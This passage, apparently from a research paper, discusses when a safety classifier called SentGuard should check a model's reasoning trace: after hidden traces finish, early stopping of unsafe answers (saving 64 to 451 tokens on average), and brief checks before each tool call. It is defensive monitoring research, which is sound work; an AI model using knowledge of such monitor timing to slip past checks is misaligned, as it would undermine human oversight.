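If the provider hides the trace, a slow check exposes none of it. The classifier can wait until the trace is complete, which gives the model time to change course and the classifier more context. Stopping sooner would still save computation. Across SentGuard's five test sets, stopping unsafe answers early saved an average of between 64 and 451 tokens per answer.

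Speed matters again if the provider checks the text before each tool call, as Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest. A 36-millisecond pause before each call would usually be short compared with the tool's running time, and the classifier would have far fewer chances to stop the work by mistake than if it judged every token.
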